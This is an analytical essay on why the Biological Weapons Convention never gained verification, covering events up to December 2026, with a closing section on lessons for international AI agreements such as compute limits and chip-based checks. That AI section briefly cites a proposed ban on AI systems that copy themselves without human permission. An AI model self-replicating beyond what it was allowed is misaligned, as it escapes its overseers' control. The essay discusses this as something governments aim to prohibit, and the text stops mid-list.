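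Resolution 1540 required countries to adopt the criminal laws that Bush had only recommended in November 2001. It also avoided the consensus rule, because the 15 members of the Security Council decided for every country. Some developing countries objected that the Council was acting as a world legislature. Others accepted the aim but lacked the money and trained officials to carry it out.

None of these arrangements inspects states for compliance with the Convention. States report to a Security Council committee on how they carry out Resolution 1540, and the committee can ask questions and arrange help, but it cannot send inspectors into a laboratory. The resolution also deals mainly with what private groups might do. A government could pass every law the resolution requires and guard its laboratories well while running a secret weapons programme inside them.

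## What took the protocol's place, from 2002 to 2026

For two decades after the United States rejected the draft protocol, no meeting of the Convention's members had a mandate to work on verification. The members mostly held annual meetings on narrower topics, under a bargain they reached when the suspended Review Conference resumed in November 2002. They restored verification to their agenda in 2022, and by August 2026 they had almost agreed to set up a group to discuss it.

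### The bargain of November 2002

The United States had wanted even less. At a private meeting in September 2002, it proposed to its Western partners that the conference last no more than a day and decide only to meet again in 2006. Chevrier (2002), in *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?*, reports that many of these governments complained to Washington. Tóth, still the conference's president, consulted widely and presented a draft decision on the opening day, 11 November. The Americans reportedly insisted that nobody change a word of it, and some Western delegates feared that the US delegation would walk out if the meeting dragged on.

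Under Tóth's draft, members would meet for a week each year, after two weeks of preparation by experts. Each year had set topics:

- 2003: national laws against biological weapons, and the security of dangerous germs and toxins
- 2004: international responses to alleged attacks and suspicious outbreaks, including investigations, and the surveillance of infectious disease
- 2005: codes of conduct for scientists

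All the topics came from proposals Bolton had made a year earlier. The meetings could promote common understanding but had no power to negotiate a treaty, and any decision required consensus. The 2006 Review Conference would consider the results and decide what to do next.

Mexico, Cuba, Iran, India and Pakistan each opposed the draft at some point during the week, and several Western delegates privately wanted changes too. The conference nevertheless adopted it unchanged on 14 November. Chevrier thinks this was mainly because no delegation wanted to be blamed for a conference that ended with nothing. The Non-Aligned states then put on record that the decision had "many ambiguities", while the Western Group called it "clear and self-explanatory".

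Washington had avoided any return to the protocol, and the other governments had avoided four years without meetings. But the conference ended without a final declaration, even though the governments had settled most of the text in December 2001. Its final document left out those agreed passages and a nearly finished agreement on better confidence-building reports. The first Review Conference after the anthrax letters was also the first not to declare its determination to exclude the use of biological weapons.

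### A small office and a second American refusal

In 2006 the Sixth Review Conference continued the annual meetings and created an Implementation Support Unit inside the UN disarmament office in Geneva. The unit was set up with three staff, compared with about 250 for the organisation proposed in the draft protocol. The unit organises meetings, collects the confidence-building reports and helps governments fill them in, but it cannot check whether the reports are true.

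The unit remains small, even after the 2022 Review Conference added one post. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a series of reports by Richard Guthrie, who attends the meetings, describes a $600,000 expense as roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's annual budget, which implies a total of about $2 million.

In December 2009 Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Convention's annual meeting that the United States would not seek to revive the protocol negotiations. Supporters of a protocol had had some reason to expect a change when Barack Obama became president that year, because his administration was friendlier to arms control than its predecessor and was negotiating a new nuclear arms treaty with Russia.

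Tauscher said that a government could easily disguise a weapons programme within legitimate activities, and rapid advances in biology made violations even harder to detect. The administration had concluded that a legally binding protocol would not provide meaningful verification or greater security. It preferred to build confidence through openness and to raise doubts about compliance directly with the governments concerned. Tauscher also presented a new American strategy against biological threats, which emphasised cooperation against infectious disease, whatever its cause.

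Mahley had made the same argument about detection in 2001. Because a more sympathetic administration also accepted it, the original rejection is harder to attribute mainly to President Bush's dislike of treaties. The 2001 decision did more harm, however, because it stopped a negotiation that more than 50 countries wanted to finish. In 2009 the United States declined to restart a negotiation that had been dormant for eight years.

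Later Review Conferences made small changes. In 2011 members revised the confidence-building forms and set up a database to match requests for help with offers. Several delegations have since called the database underused. According to CBW Events, Iran used the consensus rule to considerably weaken the outcomes of the 2016 and 2022 conferences.

### The working group of 2022

The 2022 Review Conference still achieved more than most. It created a working group, open to all members, to find ways of strengthening the Convention, and gave it 15 days of substantive meetings a year for four years. The group had seven topics:

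- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation, meaning the laws and controls that each state needs to carry out the treaty
- help for states that suffer a biological attack, and preparation for one
- the Convention's organisation and finances

The conference also decided in principle to create two standing mechanisms and asked the working group to design them. The first would provide scientific advice. A small committee of independent experts would assess new developments in biology, and a group of all members would discuss its findings. The second would organise cooperation. A steering group of up to 20 states would oversee projects such as training and laboratory support, and a trust fund would help pay for them.

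Neither mechanism would involve inspections, but both matter to verification partly because of the old bargain between security and trade. Richer states tend to care more about the scientific mechanism and developing states about the cooperation mechanism, so members are unlikely to adopt one without the other. Some governments now treat a future group on verification as a third part of the package.

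The working group was also bound by the consensus rule. In late 2024 many members wanted to hold a Special Conference the next year to adopt the two mechanisms early. Russia blocked the plan near the end of the December session, arguing that the group's mandate did not allow it. The plan's supporters rejected that interpretation. Russia's objections to how observers take part in the annual Meeting of States Parties also reduced that meeting to formalities in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

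Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who has chaired the working group since 2024, tried to broker a compromise on Article X at the 2001 Review Conference. In December 2025 he adopted a Canadian suggestion to drop any amendment that only one delegation supported, telling delegates, "Consensus here is not a veto." The rule sped up work on individual paragraphs, but any member could still refuse the finished report. By the end of the week the group had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half the text.

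### President Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly endorsed verification, telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

The arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders examined the proposal in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). The proposal took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan for it. Russia nevertheless called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025).

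The administration gave its first public explanation on 15 December, at a lunchtime event beside the annual meeting in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested several uses:

- improving the confidence-building reports and helping governments to complete them
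- flagging research that might be a cause for concern
- monitoring supply chains, detecting attacks early and tracing who was responsible
- screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that malicious buyers cannot obtain the ingredients of a weapon

Several of these would be useful, but most concern reporting, attacks by private groups or the response to an attack. Flagging suspicious research comes closest to verification. DiNanno said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", a much weaker claim than the president's. At the end of his speech he called for new thinking about verification but did not mention AI. Officials from three other departments mostly described uses in medicine, disease monitoring and threat analysis. When someone from an independent organisation asked how AI could be made ready for verification and how anyone would know it worked, the speakers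 avoided the question.

The United States submitted no paper on the system to the December session. When the working group met again in August 2026, the only new working paper came from Iran and dealt with attacks on medical and biological facilities. Zanders concluded that the president had never had a concrete system in mind.

Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, also doubted that AI could solve the verification problem, but thought governments should treat the speech as a political opportunity. An American president had spoken in favour of verification, and members might keep his interest by proposing projects that used American AI. Fluegel wrote this 11 days before the Geneva event and already saw that the opportunity was fading.

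The most detailed proposal came from outside the government. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests a voluntary one-year trial. Software would compare states' confidence-building reports with scientific papers, budgets and purchasing records, and look for gaps or sudden changes. Human analysts would review anything it flagged, and the government concerned could reply. If doubts remained, members could use the consultations that Article V already provides.

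Software of this kind might detect a purchase like Iraq's order of growth medium for Al Hakam, but only if a government or company had published a record of it. If the software flagged something odd, members would still need a right to visit the site, which the Convention does not give them.

The available data are also limited. The support unit's 2025 annual report counted 113 confidence-building reports, of which 74 were closed to the public. The other 39 cover about a fifth of the Convention's 189 members. Governments could let the system use the closed reports, which they already share with one another, but they would then have to agree on who runs it. A system limited to public data would also subject open countries to more scrutiny than secretive ones, so countries that publish their reports might come under more suspicion.

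Guthrie also warned that a shared system trained on secret intelligence might leak it, and that governments might not trust a result if nobody could explain how the system had reached it. Annett (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, accepts AI as an aid to analysts but not as a replacement for human judgment about compliance. False alarms would also be a problem, as they would have been for visiting inspectors, because real violations are rare.

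### The text after the August 2026 session

The working group's negotiations owed little to the American proposal. Delegates mark text green once they have agreed on it in a formal meeting and yellow if they have agreed only informally. Green and yellow text made up about 60 per cent of the draft report at the start of the February 2026 session and 75 per cent at the end, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports a figure of 93.5 per cent after the August session.

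That figure may overstate how close states are to agreement. Tóth had put the final declaration at 95 per cent settled on the day the 2001 conference broke down, and Meyer warned in February 2026 that the remaining text might be the hardest part. Delegations can also go back on informal agreements, as they did on the first day in August, when they reopened several yellow paragraphs that they had accepted in private. Even the green text is provisional, because states need not stand by any of it if they cannot agree on the whole.

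CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the main disputes:

| Issue | What divides the members | Position after the August session |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force of verification measures | Some want every measure to be legally binding; others would accept a mixture. The United States questioned the "legally binding" wording | Almost all the points on what future talks may cover are agreed |
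| Consensus in the new bodies | Some want it for every decision; others say it has become a veto | Chair set it aside |
| Powers of the annual meeting | Some would let it take decisions between Review Conferences; others would not | Chair set it aside |
| Sanctions and refused exports | Importing states want to challenge refusals; exporting states want to keep control | Partly agreed |
| Trust fund | The United States objected to wording that would allow money from outside the membership, such as from the European Union | Not agreed |

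Members disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. If so, they may have to wait for a new treaty before starting any. But if voluntary measures also count, states that want a treaty may fear that these will replace it, as the United States intended its 2001 proposals to do. China restated its support for a binding protocol in November 2025.

The general objections of Iran and Russia worried other delegations most. Iran has argued that all seven topics deserve equal treatment, which makes it harder to move ahead on verification or the mechanisms alone. Russia's objections have more often been procedural. In December 2025 it spoke more often than any other delegation, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was trying to use up the time. A week before the August session, ministers from Iran and Russia agreed to cooperate more closely in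 international forums and specifically mentioned the Convention.

The United States also caused some of the delays. Besides the trust fund, it opposed a reference to Chinese-backed guidelines for scientists, which it had supported in 2022. It was the only country to stay out of a compromise on how to choose scientific experts.

### Agreeing to talk about verification

If the members adopt the report, they will be agreeing to discuss verification, but not to declare laboratories, admit visitors or accept investigations. The report proposes another working group, open to all members. An earlier draft would have had this group examine "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate also covered "possible verification measures", but it required the group to draft a legal instrument, whereas the new group would first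 have to establish whether members wanted one.

In discussions in August 2025, most delegations thought that verification should start with national declarations and that an international body should evaluate them, but they disagreed about what should happen next. They had not decided which sites and activities to cover, or how much certainty to require. Guthrie points out that nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of verification for the Convention since VEREX reported in 1993. Some delegations proposed new practice inspections, which could be valuable if the organisers hid a mock weapons programme for the inspectors to find. Apparently, none of the trials in the 1990s included one.

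Progress would be slow even without further obstruction. The new group would meet for about 20 days a year and report to the Review Conference due in 2032, and treaty negotiations might follow. In December 2025 some delegates estimated that even if negotiations began at once, it would be a decade or more before a new organisation could take on tasks such as running a fund. If negotiations began after 2032, there might be no inspectors until the 2040s.

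The agreement would still be a real change, because for two decades members could not formally work on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, credits it with breaking "a 21-year-old deadlock". In August 2026 he was optimistic about a final agreement, but warned that the whole process might collapse without one.

The working group opened its last session on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the Review Conference could take up the report in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

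Guthrie thought that if the group failed, many governments would be unwilling to spend another four years on a similar process. Some delegates were already talking about working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty has no equivalent of Article X, so its members could avoid the argument over trade and assistance. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, and any verification under it would probably start after an attack.

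## Why the attacks did not revive verification

Many people expected the anthrax letters to bring the United States back to the protocol. In *Arms Control without Arms Control*, Roberts (2003) recalled this expectation and admitted that the American refusal seemed counterintuitive while the public feared another attack. He was writing for a US Air Force research institute and supported the refusal. His main text correctly dates the rejection to 25 July 2001, but his summary dates it to December, which makes it look like a response to the letters.

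The attacks also brought Washington goodwill. At the Arms Control Association's briefing in November 2001, Leonard said the July decision had angered European governments, but that "an enormous wave of sympathy" after 11 September had removed any wish to retaliate. In *Return to Geneva*, Pearson and Sims (2002) called what followed a missed opportunity. They thought other governments would have looked favourably on the American proposals if Washington had developed them further instead of presenting them on a "take-it-or-leave-it basis".

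The declaration that delegates had nearly finished on 7 December supports this view, since much of it suited the United States. But sympathy did not necessarily help the protocol. In September a European official had told Brugger that the attacks might soften criticism of whatever Washington proposed instead of the protocol. Goodwill gave the United States a chance to strengthen the Convention, but that would include verification only if Washington wanted it.

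### A decision already made

The United States rejected the draft protocol ten weeks before a laboratory identified the first case of anthrax. Officials gave the same reasons for the rejection after the attacks as before, which suggests that those reasons did not depend on anything the attacks changed.

Roberts, who holds this view, traces the American doubts back half a century. A 1951 report to President Truman called it "practically impossible" to detect biological warfare work through inspections. In 1991 Ronald Lehman, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Review Conference that weapons work in dual-use plants has no distinctive signs, that any inspections governments could agree on would miss secret sites and create false confidence, and that foreign inspectors might steal government and commercial secrets. Mahley made much the same case in July 2001,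 and Bolton repeated much of it that November. In Tokyo in August 2002, Bolton was still saying that traditional arms control measures, applied to biology, "yield no benefit and actually do great harm".

The letters could still have made a protocol seem more valuable, because they made a biological attack easier to imagine. How much more valuable depends on how far someone thought the protocol would reduce the chance of an attack, since its benefit is roughly that reduction multiplied by the harm an attack would do. Suppose a supporter believed that the protocol would cut the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If the letters doubled the harm the supporter expected from an attack, they also doubled the protocol's expected benefit.

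An unnamed American official had said in July that the draft protocol had "zero benefits" and substantial costs. Someone who believed this had no reason to reconsider after the letters, since a greater threat would not give the protocol any benefits, and perhaps had more reason to worry about biodefense.

The attacks could therefore make both sides more certain of their existing views. In May 2002 the leaders of the European Union and 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries declared that a legally binding instrument was the best way to strengthen the Convention. The European Union had already wanted one before the letters were sent.

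The US rejection of the protocol in July does not fully explain its actions at the Review Conference in December. The United States could have let the Ad Hoc Group's mandate lie dormant with little consequence, but it risked the whole conference to end it. Doubts about verification did not make rejection inevitable either, since the Clinton administration had shared them and negotiated anyway.

### Terrorists instead of states

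A treaty binds governments, but after September 2001 Americans mainly feared terrorists. Roberts quotes a senior official who said the anthrax attacks showed that a treaty was "not the be-all and end-all" of stopping biological weapons. He adds, rightly, that the protocol would not have prevented the letters. After he retired, Mahley made a similar argument in *A Personal Assessment of the BWC Protocol Negotiations* (2010). He granted that a treaty can oblige governments to prosecute terrorists on their territory, but thought more direct measures would work better.

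If this change in the perceived threat had driven American policy, we would expect the proposals of November 2001 to be new and officials to be less interested in state programmes. Most of the new money and laws did cover attacks by anyone, or individuals who handled germs, but the diplomatic proposals were largely old. Moodie told the November briefing that the United States had already sought a commitment to criminal laws at the 1991 Review Conference. Mahley had suggested codes of ethics and a stronger Australia Group on the day he rejected the draft protocol. Bolton still spent much of his opening speech in Geneva discussing six states.

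States and terrorists are also harder to separate than this argument implies. Elisa Harris, the former Clinton official, warned at the same briefing that a national weapons programme could end up helping terrorists. A treaty that restrained such programmes might therefore protect against terrorism indirectly. She was unwilling to rely on governments that sponsored terrorists to prosecute them. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, a 2002 article in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the letters had made it more urgent to strengthen the treaty against states as well as terrorists.

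Fear of terrorism gave officials a persuasive argument for a decision they had already made and influenced where the money went, but it was not the main reason they rejected the protocol. In the July statement, which Dando and Whitby quote, Mahley complained that the draft would do little to deter "those countries seeking to develop biological weapons".

### One legislature, or Geneva and the Senate

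Congress could pay for vaccines and regulate laboratories by passing ordinary laws. A protocol needed consensus in Geneva and then approval by two-thirds of the US Senate, where 34 members could block it. A government under pressure to act quickly would prefer domestic measures.

Mahley's retrospective comes closest to this explanation. He writes that the protocol never won enthusiastic support from the American military or the drug industry, and had no chance of Senate approval without that support. The chemical industry, by contrast, had backed the chemical weapons treaty from the start.

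He attributes part of the drug companies' hostility to an earlier set of inspections. After learning about the Soviet weapons programme, the United States and Britain demanded access to suspected sites. In return, Moscow obtained the right to visit American and British sites, including a few owned by companies. The Soviet and later Russian visitors did not accuse the American plants of making weapons, but they said they could not "rule out" that someone might convert them. The companies readily told others about the experience. It also added to the Defense Department's worries, because proving that a biodefense laboratory could not be misused would be just as hard.

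The companies then learned that the protocol might affect them more than they had thought. Many believed they were exempt because their plants officially operated at a lower safety level than the plants the negotiators had in mind. On friendly practice visits, members of the American negotiating team found that the companies' plants often followed the stricter procedures of the next safety level, usually to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, so more American sites might have been open to inspection than anyone had expected.

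The speed of the domestic response fits this explanation. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act three weeks after the first death, whereas the protocol talks had lasted six years. Like the Act, Resolution 1540 did not need consensus among the Convention's members.

However, the protocol never reached the Senate, which had approved the chemical treaty. The consensus rule in Geneva may also have been less of an obstacle than it looked. In *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, Tucker reviewed a history of the talks by Jez Littlewood, who had worked for their secretariat. Littlewood counted 28 states that wanted 87 changes to Tóth's text, some of them contradictory. Even so, according to the review, the other opponents could not have blocked the protocol outright if the United States had supported it. Ward, however, thought failure was inevitable.

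The United States could have spent billions on biodefense while its diplomats kept negotiating the protocol. Even if a treaty is too hard to ratify to be depended on, that is a poor reason to insist that other countries stop discussing it.

### The value of secrecy

Roberts warned that detailed declarations could give terrorists a "roadmap" to weaknesses in American defenses. This danger seemed more real after someone had used anthrax, and the growing biodefense programme gave the government more to protect. In December 2001 the editorial *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC* listed the fear of exposing biodefense and intelligence work among the White House's motives. Moodie, who supported rejecting the protocol, agreed that concern about biodefense was one of the reasons.

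But Mahley had already raised that concern in July, and no public evidence shows that the letters gave it decisive weight.

The editorial argued for the protocol on the grounds that if even its weak visits might reveal American secrets, a government with an illegal programme could not be sure of hiding it either. This reasoning works best for declared sites, so American officials could believe without contradiction that the protocol would expose their own secrets but not those of a government that cheated.

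The Obama administration's actions in 2009 are stronger evidence that secrecy was not the main obstacle. The United States had far more biodefense work to protect by then, yet the administration promised to work towards publishing its annual confidence-building reports and said it would invite the chair of the Convention's meetings to visit the biodefense campus at Fort Detrick. Tucker called these "token gestures" in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*, and they were much less than the protocol would have required. But the administration became slightly more open while still refusing a protocol.

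### No state to accuse

The evidence increasingly pointed to an American laboratory as the source of the spores. If investigators had traced them to Iraq, the letters would have looked like exactly the kind of violation that a protocol was meant to address. This is a plausible reason why verification did not revive, because governments had taken it up in the 1990s after learning about state programmes, but Roberts and the Bradford authors do not offer this explanation.

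Having states to accuse did not lead Washington to seek international inspections under the Convention. It did not ask for an investigation of any of the countries that Bolton had named. In talking points for a meeting of Western governments in September 2002, which Pearson and Sims quote, it even offered not to "name names" if the resumed Review Conference was very short. Washington evidently cared more about avoiding a long meeting than about confronting violators there.

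In autumn 2002 the United States sought new inspections in Iraq through the Security Council, and in March 2003 it went to war. An Iraqi link to the letters might therefore have brought an earlier confrontation with Iraq without reviving the protocol. Nobody can test this directly, because investigators found no state sponsor.

### Distrust of treaties

Critics at the time gave a more political explanation. In an article for the Arms Control Association, Rosenberg wrote of the administration's "demonstrated antipathy to arms treaties", and the December editorial called the White House "ill-disposed to multilateral arms-control measures generally". Harris made a narrower charge, borrowing the phrase "à la carte multilateralism" from Richard Haass, the State Department's director of policy planning. She thought the administration worked with other countries when it suited American interests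 but avoided legal obligations that limited its freedom. Moodie rejected the general charge and said officials had studied the protocol carefully and concluded that it would not achieve its purpose.

The administration's wider record gives the critics some support. It had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and six days after asking to end the biological talks it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Harris's version fits the evidence better than the idea that the administration disliked all international rules, because it supported Resolution 1540, which mostly required other governments to adopt laws and controls like those the United States already had.

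President Obama did not revive the protocol, although he favoured arms control and had set out an ambitious programme of nuclear disarmament in Prague in April 2009. This suggests that distrust of treaties was not the main reason it stayed abandoned. Ellen Tauscher, who announced his administration's decision that December, had been a member of Congress during the anthrax attacks, and in the same speech she recalled the fear they caused. A year earlier, a bipartisan commission led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent had called the 2001 withdrawal from the talks "fundamentally sound".

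Obama's decision shows that an American government could refuse the protocol without distrusting treaties in general. The Bush administration's distrust may still have mattered, because the two governments faced different choices. In 2001, a complete draft had wide support. By 2009, as Tucker explains, reviving the talks would almost certainly have meant returning to the flawed mandate of 1994, and dual-use biotechnology had spread much further.

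Both administrations refused a verification protocol, but they differed over further meetings. Tauscher asked for a fuller programme of meetings after the 2011 Review Conference, whereas the Bush administration had at first wanted none between 2002 and 2006. Distrust of multilateral negotiation helps explain why the Bush administration not only rejected the draft but also tried to close the forum.

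### What had been different in 1991 to 1994

Alarming revelations about Iraq and the Soviet Union had earlier built support for negotiations on verification, but the United States did not change its policy as soon as they came out.

| Period | President | Recent events | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | George H. W. Bush | UN inspectors begin to uncover Iraq's programme | Blocks negotiations but accepts an expert study |
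| 1993–94 | Bill Clinton | Russia admits the Soviet programme; governments conclude the chemical treaty | Supports negotiations |
| 2001 | George W. Bush | Anthrax letters, after the July rejection | Asks to end the negotiations |
| 2009 | Barack Obama | The FBI blames an American scientist for the letters | Declines to revive the negotiations |

All four administrations doubted that anyone could verify the Convention, so this doubt cannot by itself explain why only the Clinton administration supported negotiations. Clinton's officials thought an imperfect protocol was worth having. Littlewood argues that George W. Bush's officials returned to the early-1990s view that imperfect verification was worse than none.

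The discoveries in Iraq and Yeltsin's admission did not persuade the first Bush administration to support verification, and US policy changed only under a new president. The revelations mattered because they strengthened other governments' demands for verification. Pressure from European allies helped to produce the VEREX study, which kept verification under discussion until the United States was ready to negotiate. By the time of the 2001 attacks, a new administration that opposed the protocol had already taken office. To return to the talks, it would have had to reverse a decision it had announced only months earlier.

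Inspections of declared and suspected sites were also a more obvious response to the earlier disclosures, which concerned secret government programmes, than to the anthrax letters. At the time, the chemical treaty seemed to offer a working model, and Leonard recalled that the Soviet government had softened its opposition to on-site inspections before the country broke up. By 2001 negotiators had spent six years adapting that model to biology, and the United States had rejected the result. The visits that followed the Soviet disclosures had also made some American companies more hostile to inspections.

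The political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy change helps to explain why a crisis may favour one policy over another. As Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* explains, he proposed that three "streams" must come together before a "policy window" opens: a problem that people recognise, a solution that is ready to use, and favourable politics. The letters made biological attack an urgent problem. Biodefense already had programmes that Congress could expand, and politicians from both parties wanted to protect the public. The protocol had a complete text but no support from the White House.

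A crisis can change even the policies that benefit from it. Avery (2004), in *Bioterrorism, fear, and public health reform*, studied advocates who had used the fear of bioterrorism to seek better public health services in general, and concluded that the bioterrorism programme displaced their original goals.

Kingdon's theory is less useful for judging which explanation mattered most, because it classes the Senate's voting rules, the drug industry's opposition and an administration's distrust of treaties all as politics.

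### Which explanations carry the most weight

The US decision to reject the protocol in July 2001, and the belief behind it that imperfect verification was not worth having, best explain why the attacks did not revive verification. The letters gave those who held this belief no reason to change their minds. Officials gave the same reasons before and after the attacks, and the Obama administration later accepted the central one. Biodefense grew so quickly because it was easy to act at home, but this does not explain why officials tried to abolish the Ad Hoc Group. Concern about terrorists and fear of exposing biodefense secrets both reinforced the refusal. Officials had made the secrecy argument before the attacks, while terrorism became much more prominent in their case afterwards.

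The administration's technical doubts and its distrust of treaties are much harder to separate, because either could have led it to reject the draft in July and ignore calls to reconsider in the autumn. The attempt to end the mandate suggests that distrust contributed, although a rumoured quarrel within the delegation might also explain the attempt. The classified policy review and the delegation's instructions for December could show how much each motive mattered.

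The comparison with the 1990s cannot show how much a state culprit would have mattered either. Clinton supported negotiations after revelations about state programmes, while George W. Bush opposed them after an attack by an unknown sender, so the president and the type of threat changed together. Separating their effects would require knowing how Clinton would have responded to the letters, or how Bush would have responded if the evidence had led to a foreign government.

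## How far the case is a precedent for agreements on AI

Campaigners for an international agreement on artificial intelligence cite the Convention as a success, while verification specialists cite it as a failure. The two groups are looking at different parts of its history. In 1972 governments signed a ban with no means of verifying compliance, in 2001 they failed to add one, and the anthrax letters did not change the US government's position. Each event suggests a different lesson for AI, and some of these lessons are better supported than others.

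### Rivals can sign a ban that nobody can check

Two non-profit groups run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent signatories. The organisers want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on verifiable limits, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human permission. They cite the Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both negotiated during the Cold War, as evidence that rivals can agree.

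The Convention has also lasted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how states might enter and leave such agreements, notes that members can withdraw on three months' notice and that none has. But a state can remain a member without complying. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements for lessons on AI and treats the Soviet Union as the Convention's great failure. More than 50,000 people worked in Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme. It came to light only after one of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Convention took effect.

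The red lines campaign wants an international body to verify compliance, which the 1972 Convention lacks. The Convention is therefore a precedent only for signing an agreement, and the United States gave up little by signing because Nixon had already renounced biological weapons. Governments that expect AI to decide their military and economic position would give up much more.

### Checks are hard to add later

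Wasil and colleagues come closest to drawing this lesson. They conclude that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification as a foundation, and that the Convention's lack of verification undermined later attempts to strengthen the treaty. They wrongly credit the 2001 draft to VEREX, the expert group that had finished its work in 1993, but this error does not affect their argument.

*The INTENT Framework* (2025), a biosecurity paper on NTI's website, says the Convention is hard to verify because its ban depends on malicious intent, which is difficult to prove. This suggests that an agreement on AI should set a rule whose violations outsiders can observe, and that the parties should agree on the checks at the same time.

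Despite the failure in 2001, checks can sometimes be added to an agreement later. Nuclear inspectors gained wider powers in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Checks that are included early also don't always last. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022, 11 years after it took effect.

Two obstacles in 2001 were the need for consensus among a large membership and the American belief that imperfect verification was worse than none. An agreement between the United States and China alone would avoid the first obstacle but could still run into the second.

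### A disaster may not create demand for checks

People who work on AI risk often hope for a "warning shot", a limited disaster that would frighten governments into cooperating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race between two developers to argue that a warning shot alone would change little. The harm from a disaster falls on the winner and the loser alike, so it cancels out when each developer compares winning with losing.

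As a simplified example, suppose winning the race is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. Whoever wins, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster worth −100 to each side. The winner can expect 10 − 10 = 0 and the loser 0 − 10 = −10, so winning is better by 10. If a warning shot convinces both sides that the disaster would be worth −200, the winner can expect −10 and the loser −20, so winning is still better by 10.

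The paper adds that a warning shot can speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival. In the example, each side puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent if it wins and 10 per cent if its rival wins. Winning is then better than losing by 15 when the harm from a disaster is set at 100, and by 20 when it is set at 200.

This result assumes that both sides keep racing. Suppose they could agree on a halt that avoided the disaster and was worth 0 to each. If the risks were equal, the halt would be worth as much as the winner's prospects before the warning shot and 10 more afterwards. Fear can therefore make an agreement more attractive if each side believes the other will keep it, and verification can support that belief. The officials who saw no benefit in the protocol in 2001 did not think they had such an option.

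Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful about shocks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and 11 September as evidence that a grave threat can bring even rivals to cooperate quickly. The anthrax letters arrived within weeks of 11 September, so that autumn offers evidence for both views. But much of the cooperation against terrorism required governments to act against people they already wanted to stop, whereas the protocol would have opened their own laboratories to inspection. Baker and colleagues also think states might cooperate only if they could verify one another's compliance, even after a shock.

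*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), on the global governance of AI, argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. This is compatible with what happened in 2001, since a crisis may be necessary without being enough. The letters are also only one case. They show that an attack does not always create demand for verification, but a much larger disaster might.

A disaster may also draw attention to the wrong danger. The essay *Will there be warning shots?* urges governments not to wait for a warning shot, and argues that the AI in a survivable disaster would probably be much less capable than the systems its authors fear most. The anthrax letters similarly drew attention away from state programmes.

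### Germs, chips and algorithms

Developers train the most capable AI models by processing data on thousands of specialised chips for months. This produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model without repeating the training. The chips are much easier to find and count than most biological equipment, but the weights and the methods used to produce them are not.

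| Feature | Biology | Large training runs | Weights, algorithms and small runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Vaccine and weapons work share nearly all their equipment | The same chips can train civilian and military models | One model or method can serve both purposes |
| Sites | Very numerous; a dangerous one can fit in a room | Data centres with thousands of chips and a large power supply | Offices, small data centres or several sites linked together |
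| Copying | A starter culture can grow into a stock within days | Chips need complex factories | Files and ideas cost almost nothing to copy |
| Secrets | Biodefense work and drug production | Military uses, code and training data | Weights and unpublished research |
| Change | New techniques create new agents | Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed | A new method can spread before rules catch up |

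An agreement on the use of chips could avoid the problem of intent by limiting the number of calculations in a training run. Inspectors could in principle measure these without asking what the developer wanted the model for. But Baker and colleagues point out that showing a run stayed within the limit does not show that the limit prevents the danger. Russia's proposed thresholds for germs had the same flaw.

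A limit on computing also weakens with time. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a training run that takes 8,000 chips today would take 1,000 after three years. The real rate may differ, but any steady improvement would eventually bring dangerous work below a fixed limit. Dangerous training runs would then be harder to distinguish from ordinary computing, and verifying limits on AI would be more like verifying limits on biological weapons.

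### The proposals and their gaps

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that developers use their declared chips as they claim, and making sure that nobody has undeclared ones. The biological protocol had the same division, and its critics thought it hopeless at the second task. For AI, the paper describes six "layers" of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
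- devices that record the data passing between chips
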